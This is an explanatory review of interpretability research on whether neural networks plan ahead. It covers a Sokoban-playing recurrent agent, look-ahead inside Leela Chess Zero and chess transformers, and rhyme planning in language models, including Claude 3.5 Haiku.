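These examples were selected, but the average scores also suggest that the network improves its plans. Over five thinking steps, the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately from tick to tick. The 2024 study found that plans changed faster during pacing, with the F1 score rising by 0.96 percentage points per step in cycles, compared with 0.60 in other steps at the same stage of a level.

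Bush and colleagues also measured how the number of thinking steps the agent needs depends on the length of a corridor. They built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The player starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto the nearer target, but doing so blocks the corridor. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half the levels. Each extra step covered about four more squares, as one would expect if a path spreads backward from the far end at a steady speed. The test does not show how the time depends on the number of alternative routes.

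### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by editing them. A linear probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding those weights to a square's activations pushes the activations towards that label.

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the shorter option. The researchers added the vector for "never" at the squares on the short route and the vector for a direction at the first square of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of the same strength.

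| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples the researchers show, they edited only the first square on the long route, and the rest of that route then appeared in the plan. They also marked the short route as "never", and the interventions succeeded less often without those marks, especially for the player's path.

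The levels were also simple and purpose-built. In ordinary hard levels, the 2024 study used a more precise editing method and changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when any alternative direction counted, provided the change didn't immediately make the level unsolvable. For the player's direction, the corresponding rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. When the researchers stopped pushing the agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it, much as the trained networks in the spacetime attractor research returned to the better route.

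Bush and colleagues examined the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once probes could read the two concepts well. We would expect this if the agent uses extra time to improve its plans, although many other abilities also improve early in training.

### Path channels

Probes can show where a plan is, but not how the weights produce it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read the plan without probes. The agent has 32 channels in each of its three layers, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value means the agent will push a box right from that square.

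They inspected every channel by hand and classified 59 as path channels. Of these, 20 represent box pushes, 10 represent the player's moves and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mostly represent the next move or target positions, or have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term one.

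To test the classification, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, so that they contained only what the network could recompute from the current board:

| Channels ablated | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the middle and last rows, because both ablations affect the same number of channels. The path channels matter more for carrying a plan from one move to the next.

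The researchers then edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move. Editing the box and player channels together worked in 88.1% of cases. Editing only the box channels worked in 86.3%, and editing only the player channels in 53.2%, partly because the player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels for the next move worked in about 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels feed almost directly into the output.

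### How a route grows

A convolutional network updates its grid with kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies at every square. In the DRC agent, a kernel that connects two channels covers 3 by 3 squares, so it can pass a value from a square to its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that build routes in the following way:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels near the boxes, the targets and the player.
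2. Forward kernels extend a route from a box. If a box is due to move right from one square, it will arrive at the next square on the right, so the kernel activates "box right" there too.
3. Backward kernels do the reverse from a target. If a box has to move right from one square, it could have come from the square on the left, so the kernel activates "box right" there.
4. Turning kernels pass activation to a channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight on if they can.
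5. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from running through them.

The researchers call the kernels in steps 2 to 4 plan extension kernels. These kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, so they contain part of a model of the game. The network learned this from reward alone.

### Choosing between two equal routes

Suppose that a box has two equally short routes to a target:

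```
B → → ↓
↓ . . ↓
↓ . . ↓
→ → → T
```

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network's activations in a level with two possible routes for a box, each needing six pushes. At the box's square, the network has to choose between "down" and "right". Both routes were visible in the activations after the first ticks, with similar values for "down" and "right" at that square. The extension kernels then lengthened them from both ends.

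Meanwhile, other kernels made the directions compete. At each square, a short-term channel reinforces itself and inhibits the channels for other directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and that the rule is:

```
new value = 1.5 × own value − 0.5 × other value
```

The values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.66 and 0.34, then 0.82 and 0.18. The difference doubles each time, so even a tiny advantage soon decides the outcome. In the real network, "down" reinforced itself slightly more than "right" did, which broke the tie. The network chose at the box's square during the second step, and the extension kernels then spread the choice along the rest of the route.

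The researchers tested this by removing the kernels that connected the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active, so the competition eliminates the alternative, at least in this level. The competition doesn't affect the long-term channels, so a plan for later can survive while the network selects its next move.

### Retreating from a dead end

The extension kernels can also remove a route. In a 20 by 20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It continued straight because the kernels for that direction were stronger, but after another turn it ran into a wall. The wall produced a negative value, which the same kernels passed back along the branch. As that branch weakened, the turn at the junction became active, and the new route eventually met the one growing from the box.

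When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network did not retreat, and its planned route went through the wall. They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at places where a route had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. This prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the rate was lower for short-term channels because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions.

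This resembles dead-end filling, except that the Sokoban network retreats only along routes that it has itself extended from a box or a target.

### Larger boards and other trained agents

A network that had learned only routes that fit its training boards should fail on larger ones. The kernels can run on a grid of any size, but the agent's output layer can't, so the 2024 study replaced that layer with a small probe that predicts the next move. The modified agent solved some levels with three to four times the area of a training board. It failed on simple zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however many thinking steps it had.

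According to the 2025 study, more time didn't help because activation fades as a route gets longer. In a 40 by 40 level, the original network could not extend its routes beyond 10 to 15 squares. For illustration, if each square passed on 90% of the activation, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 1.5% after 40.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights of the kernels that update the hidden state. This let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level without retraining, which is good evidence that they had correctly identified the cause. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows a network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 level. When the weights are too large, the network can't discard wrong routes, and the other activations become chaotic.

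Four more agents, trained from different random starting weights, all had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of competition. So the method isn't an accident of one training run, though all five agents share the DRC design.

### Does the agent search?

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC agent does not search. It found no sign that the agent held several plans at once and no representation of a plan's value. The benefit of thinking time was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard best-first search algorithm, had to examine.

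The last point is weak evidence, because a network that extends many routes in parallel needs time proportional to their length, however many there are. The 2025 study also undermines the first point, because it found two routes active at once and identified the weights that eliminate one of them. The network generates alternative routes, drops those that run into walls, and acts on the one that remains.

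It is less clear what the network evaluates. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, since targets strengthen a route's activations and obstacles weaken them. But the activations do not measure a route's length. In one experiment, they started the network with two routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and kept the longer one, which had arrived with higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

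The agent therefore prefers short routes mainly because they usually connect first. This doesn't rule out search, because breadth-first search, a standard search method, extends all routes one step at a time and accepts the first to arrive, without comparing their lengths. It would also choose a long route if that route had a large enough head start.

One can equally describe the whole process as local spreading. Each square responds to its neighbours, directions compete at individual squares, and researchers have found no part of the network that scores complete routes. The DRC design makes such a process easy to learn because its activations already form a map of the board, and a kernel that extends a route at one square works at every other. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that this suits the agent to games on a grid with local moves. They found preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent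 that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but that game also takes place on a grid.

These descriptions are compatible, because a search can consist entirely of local steps, as the wavefront method does. For a single box, the evidence supports calling the process a search for a route that works, with a built-in bias towards short and straight ones. It gives less support to the idea of a general planner that compares complete solutions. (Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimizer.)

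The hardest decisions in Sokoban involve several boxes, such as which box to move first and which target each should fill. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch, or why moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes makes it choose a different and not necessarily better plan.

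## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero runs only once through its 15 layers for each position, so unlike the Sokoban agent, it can't develop a plan over several ticks or carry one into the next move. It still plays very strong chess, which it learned from a program that searches. Researchers disagree about whether it also learned to look ahead or only stored many patterns.

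### Monte Carlo tree search

The complete Leela program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more deeply than unpromising ones. The network has two outputs. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The search repeats three steps:

1. Start at the current position and keep taking the move with the highest score until reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet.
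2. Run the network on the new position to get its value and a probability for each of its moves.
3. Add the position to the tree. For every move on the way there, raise the visit count by one and update the average value.

(The name comes from older programs, which valued a position by playing random games from it.) The score in step 1 is:

```
average value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)
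```

The prior is the policy's probability for the move, the total is the number of visits to the position where the move is chosen, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high prior but shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

Suppose there are two moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Positions after A are always worth 0.4 to the player, and positions after B are always worth 0.7. If c is 1 and unvisited moves start with an average value of 0, the first ten visits all go to A. B's score then overtakes A's, and the next ten go to B. After 30 visits, A has 12 and B has 18. The program plays B because it chooses the move with the most visits, even though the policy gave A the higher prior.

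### Learning to predict the search

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* how the network learns from these searches. Leela plays against itself, using a search to choose every move. Training then adjusts the policy to match each move's share of the search visits, which in the example is 40% for A and 60% for B. The value output learns to predict the result of the game. The improved network guides better searches, which provide better training targets.

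The policy therefore amortizes the search by learning to produce roughly the same result in one forward pass. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that visit counts are an imperfect target for a network that will play without search. The counts are a noisy guide to the best move (in the example, 40% of the visits went to a clearly worse one). The training games also come from a player that searches, and a weaker player without search gets into different positions.

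### Strong chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a network can amortize another program's search. The researchers took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave 15.3 billion position-move pairs, each with an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken 24 years on a single processor. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

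To choose a move, their program runs the transformer once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The program makes this comparison outside the network and looks only one move ahead.

The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, which rules out lookup for nearly all of them. Ruoss and colleagues infer that the transformer learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. It did learn to approximate the output of that evaluation, but its performance doesn't show whether it searches, because heuristics can also generalize to new positions.

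They also compared smaller transformers with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If each added layer allowed further look-ahead, accuracy should have kept rising. However, the deeper networks had narrower layers, which may have cancelled the benefit.

The transformer rated 2895 had a rating of only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. The transformer also had some help from Stockfish. When several moves all looked completely winning, it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let it play Stockfish's choice if its top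 five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

### How much strength the search adds

The strength that search adds to a network is roughly analogous to the amortization gap, because it measures how much extra computation on each position improves the moves. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included Leela and AlphaZero, the earlier program whose design Leela follows. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 91%.

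| Network | Alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy | 1777 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela's policy | 2292 | 2858 | 566 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) | 412 |

Both tree searches used 400 simulations, each a single pass through the three steps. A difference of 566 points means Leela with search should score about 96% against its own policy network.

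These figures are only a rough guide to the gap. Elo points measure results against particular opponents, not distance from the best move, and a longer search would probably increase the differences. The search also uses the value output, which the policy network doesn't. Choosing the move that leads to the position with the best value gives Leela a rating of 2418, so a single step of explicit look-ahead gains 126 of the 566 points. In the last row, the difference includes anything the transformer failed to learn from Stockfish.

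### The squares of future moves

A gap of this size could remain whether or not the network looks a few moves ahead. To test whether Leela does, Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which simple patterns were least likely to be enough to find the best move. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. Each has one best line of play, in which Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the knight sacrifice described earlier, the first move puts the knight on g6 and the third puts the rook on h4.

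Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations. Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time, using activations from a slightly altered position. They again used the weaker network to choose the alterations, keeping those that changed Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's output very little. This was so that patching would pick out what Leela computes and the weaker network doesn't.

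As expected, patching the altered square had the largest effect in the early layers, and patching the first move's destination had the largest effect in the last layers, because Leela calculates a move's score from the squares where it starts and ends. More surprisingly, patching the third move's destination had a large effect in the middle layers. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the remaining squares averaged 0.55.

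The researchers then looked for the components that connect the third move to the first. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which independently copy information between squares. One of them, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often copies from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

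Other heads copy information along the moves a particular piece can make. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, the rook heads could connect h4 with the squares that a rook there would attack, including the king's. The researchers stopped the relevant piece's heads from copying anything out of the third move's destination, except back to that move's starting square. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This experiment comes closest to showing that Leela works out the consequences of a future move, because it concerns what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

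The probe described earlier, which read the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, imitates L12H12. It scores pairs of squares and, given the first move's destination, picks the square with the highest score.

All this evidence comes from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply goes to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the puzzles without this feature, and Jenner noted that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions. In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Daniel Filan that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect at all. Jenner guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent but often makes no difference because heuristics already give the answer.

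Bush and colleagues could write a different route into the Sokoban agent's activations, and the agent would follow it. Jenner had no comparable result for Leela, which is an important gap. Removing the directions the probe used often spoiled Leela's play, but so did other changes to the activations.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are Leela's third and fourth moves in the line. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the output in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination more accurately from Leela than from a random network, but their accuracy was low, so seven moves is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

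Cruz found that the head L12H12 matters most when the opponent replies on the square that Leela has just moved to and Leela then moves elsewhere, especially if the line ends in checkmate. It seems to respond to this sequence in the same way at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Unrelated patterns would be unlikely to share a component like this, so the reuse suggests a more general mechanism, though one that still depends on the kind of exchange. Another head, L12H17, plays a similar part in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

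Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move's destination square in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. This shows that Leela represents both lines, but the same thing would happen if it scored them independently, because the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

The value output avoids this problem because it is not divided among the moves. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test on a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A network that values a position by its best available line would respond this way. But the researchers couldn't easily find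 many suitable puzzles and never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied how a newer Leela network, BT4, handles competing moves. They broke its layers down into thousands of simpler features and found the 100 that most influenced each move. For the two most probable moves in a position, these sets overlapped by only 7%. Removing a feature affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. BT4 therefore seems to assess moves largely in parallel and to compare them mainly at the output, where it turns their scores into probabilities. This would be a form of search if each score reflected the move's predicted consequences, but a network that matched each move against stored patterns could have equally separate pathways.

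### Patterns that would leave the same traces

The LessWrong author p.b. objects that a stored pattern for the knight sacrifice would also depend on h4. This objection applies to most of these findings. A probe could find the rook's destination in such a pattern, and even the rook heads would matter, because the pattern depends on what a rook on h4 attacks.

In 2024, p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and usually have surprising solutions. p.b. took 193,704 problems from the website of a German association of problem composers and kept the 1,895 in which only one move wins. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems.

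p.b. reasoned that if Leela found these moves by looking ahead, it should do worse on deeper mates, and its value output should show that it had found a win. Instead, Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% for those it missed. If White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even when Leela had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, though it might occasionally help.

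Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard for Leela. The right first move may often have looked natural for other reasons, so Leela could choose it without finding the mate. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by discarding every puzzle that the weaker network also solved. Jenner still thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the weights to store knowledge and patterns. By the end of the exchange, the two could not easily name an experiment whose result they would predict differently.

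The low winning chances are good evidence that Leela had not foreseen the mate in most of these problems. They don't show that it never foresees one, and Jenner and colleagues never claimed that it does so in every position. The result about depth is weaker evidence, because p.b. suggests that composers give short mates more surprising first moves.

On ordinary puzzles, the trend is the reverse. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on Lichess positions with a forced mate and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right:

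| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Lin and colleagues found a similar decline. Longer mates offer more opportunities for error, but the first move also seems harder to find. After the first move of a mate in five, a mate in four remains. If BT4 solves 77.2% of mates in four, its 58.0% solve rate on mates in five means it found the first move in only about 75% of them (0.580/0.772). The same calculation gives 99% for mates in two.

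A network with limited look-ahead would show this decline, but so would one that relied on stored patterns, because it would have seen few examples of any particular long combination. Accuracy at different depths therefore can't settle the dispute.

### Forgotten puzzles

Even if Leela looks ahead, the result might not determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, and held a tournament between the moves preferred at different layers. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

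| Layer | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength hardly changes in the middle of the network, then rises sharply from layer 12, where attention head L12H12 connects the third move to the first. The lens may understate the middle layers' strength, because their activations may not suit the output layer.

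Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the correct move has the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not in the output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

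The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to check whether the look-ahead had failed. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's destination again had an unusually large influence, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers also ran the network on the positions after the correct move and after the move it had played, and its value output favored the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

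Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a preference for safe play overrides the solution. Using measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish, they found that the late layers put more weight on avoiding danger than the earlier ones did. They then added a calculated change to the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had missed before and lost 129 that it had solved. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

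When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up. The mistake is an amortization gap in an individual case, not a flaw in the training objective. The network uses the same weights for every position, and a caution that is right in most of them suppresses the winning sacrifice in this one.

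Results for BT4 also suggest that this caution is useful overall. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues traced the original low probability to features that gave too much weight to White's need to defend.

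Look-ahead may not have found the solution in every forgotten puzzle. With so many layers, a correct move could briefly rank first by chance. The early and middle layers also favour aggressive moves, which are often the answer to a puzzle. With steering, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the steering's success probably comes from making the network more aggressive.

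The most direct evidence comes from puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the output. In 29.9% of these, zeroing the one weight in L12H12 was enough to remove the move from first place. In at least those cases, the network found the solution with the help of the third move's square and then discarded it. An algorithm can therefore be present and active in a network without deciding the move, so identifying look-ahead in Leela does not show that Leela always plays the result.

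### Which findings separate search from stored patterns

The results from patching, the probe and L12H12 show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in some tactical positions. This is look-ahead, but the results don't rule out p.b.'s explanation. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments on longer lines can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching either.

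The piece-movement heads and L12H12 contribute to many different tactics, so they are stronger evidence against a collection of separate patterns. But p.b. accepts that Leela has general components, such as one that determines whether a piece can reach a square. The disagreement is about whether Leela can combine them correctly in a tactic it has never seen.

Testing this requires positions unlike those in training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests another transformer, trained to copy moves, on variants of chess. These include Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which one side has only pawns. The transformer reliably followed the rules and often played sensibly, but it adapted its strategy less well than programs with explicit search. This suggests that it learned general rules of movement but not a general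 search. The evidence is indirect, because a network that searched a few moves ahead and then evaluated the positions by the standards of ordinary chess would have the same weakness.

p.b.'s proposal to remove a tactical motif from only the checkmate examples would be a sharper test, but it requires control over the training data, which the experiments on Leela didn't have.

There is even less evidence that Leela compares lines by their consequences. The two-line patching and the separate pathways in BT4 are both consistent with a network that scores each move by pattern. The unpublished test with two ways to begin a checkmate comes closer to testing this, because it examines how the prospects of different lines combine into one value, but it covers only a few positions.

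## Planning ahead in language models

Leela outputs one move per position, whereas a language model writes hundreds of tokens, each of which limits what can follow. Someone who writes a rhyming poem without thinking ahead may reach the end of a line and find that no rhyming word fits. Language models can write good rhymes, even though pretraining only rewards them for predicting the next token.

### How next-token training can reward preparation

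During training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once, and its loss is the sum of the losses at all positions. The computation at the fifth token produces a prediction of the sixth, but it also leaves activations that the network can read at every later token through attention. If different activations at the fifth token would improve the prediction of the twentieth, gradient descent shifts the weights to produce them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum over pairs of positions:

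```
gradient = sum, over all i and all j ≥ i, of
           the gradient of the loss at position j
           with respect to the weights as used at position i
```

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. The terms with j > i reward the network for preparing later ones.

Training weakens this reward because the training text supplies the correct next token even if the network predicted a different one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a network that should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". If it predicts "a" instead, it still receives "an" and can continue as if it had planned correctly. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes, may put more pressure on it to plan.

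### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Activations at one token can help predict later tokens for two reasons. One is what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, where the network computes features that don't help with the present prediction but are likely to help later. The other is breadcrumbs, which are features that the network computes for the present prediction and that happen to be useful later. In a French text, a feature that represents the language is a breadcrumb because it helps predict both the next token and later ones. At the end of a line of verse, a feature for the sound "-ight" would be pre-cached because it helps predict the last word of the next line but does little to predict the first.

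To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the j > i gradient terms. Such a myopic network can still read its activations from earlier positions, but training doesn't adjust those activations to help later predictions. If it performs as well as an ordinary network, then breadcrumbs, features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones, are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance.

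The first experiment uses a task that requires preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x and usually has to output that number. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The network can do this easily if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, then adds up the stored values when necessary. A network that stores no sines has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder with only two layers.

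The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance, and linear probes could read them after the first layer. With p = 0.3, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. With p = 0.01, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰), but the ordinary network still computed it in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10.

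On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not read earlier tokens reached 5.33. Removing the reward for preparation therefore eliminated only about 6% of the benefit of context (0.12 out of 2.05). Wu and colleagues also trained a network that read the ordinary network's earlier activations but optimized only its own next prediction. It reached 3.26, so the ordinary network gives up very little accuracy on its next prediction in order to prepare.

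The gap grew with size across Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that larger ones do some pre-caching. However, all these models trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so they had little opportunity to prepare far ahead.

Breadcrumbs also explain why a probe can often predict later tokens from a model's activations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes linear maps that predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2. These maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly help predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many future tokens even though the model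 needs no plan to produce them.

Planning that only a few kinds of text require would barely show up in averages over ordinary text. Rhyming verse is a better place to look for it, because the first line determines the sound of a word that comes much later.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes couplets. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of Haiku's layers that process each token separately, using 30 million features that often represent recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, they could trace which features activated which others in a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the second network, not Haiku, they tested its predictions by changing the features in Haiku.

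In their main example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line compares the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that Haiku improvised and looked for a rhyme only at the end. The graph showed a different process:

1. The token "it" activates features for its rhyming sound.
2. At the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line, these features activate others for "rabbit" and "habit".
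3. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote "rabbit" itself.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", "green" became more likely as the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

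They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It usually built a sensible line around the word. In a poem about moonlight, for example, the new line ended with a meadow's "verdant green". But after a line that ended in "Claude", it wrote that the bot "tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme. So Haiku can write towards a target word that doesn't rhyme, at least when the word is injected.

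These experiments are good evidence of look-ahead, because Haiku represents a future word and uses it to choose the words that lead up to it. It is less clear how often Haiku does this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their imitation of Haiku lacked the right features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. They found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes.

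An attribution graph also explains only one prompt at a time, and the same features might have a different role in another poem. The graph takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why Haiku attends to the line break. It adds error terms for whatever the features don't capture. The injections cover more cases and show what Haiku does with a target, but they don't show how it normally selects one.

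### Information that most models don't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tests whether other models also plan rhymes at the line break. It studies 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and distinguishes two findings that are easy to confuse. A position contains a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from the activations there much better than from those at other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a poem with another rhyme makes the model write that other rhyme.

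The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes for a token eight places ahead did far better than guessing from word frequencies in couplets, but no better in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break also clearly outperformed one at the first token of the second line. This advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, models of up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage.

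Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of poems whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They used five pairs and 20 continuations of each. The table shows how often the continuation rhymed with the substituted word when they patched all layers at one position. (The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

| Model | Patch at last word of first line | Patch at line break |
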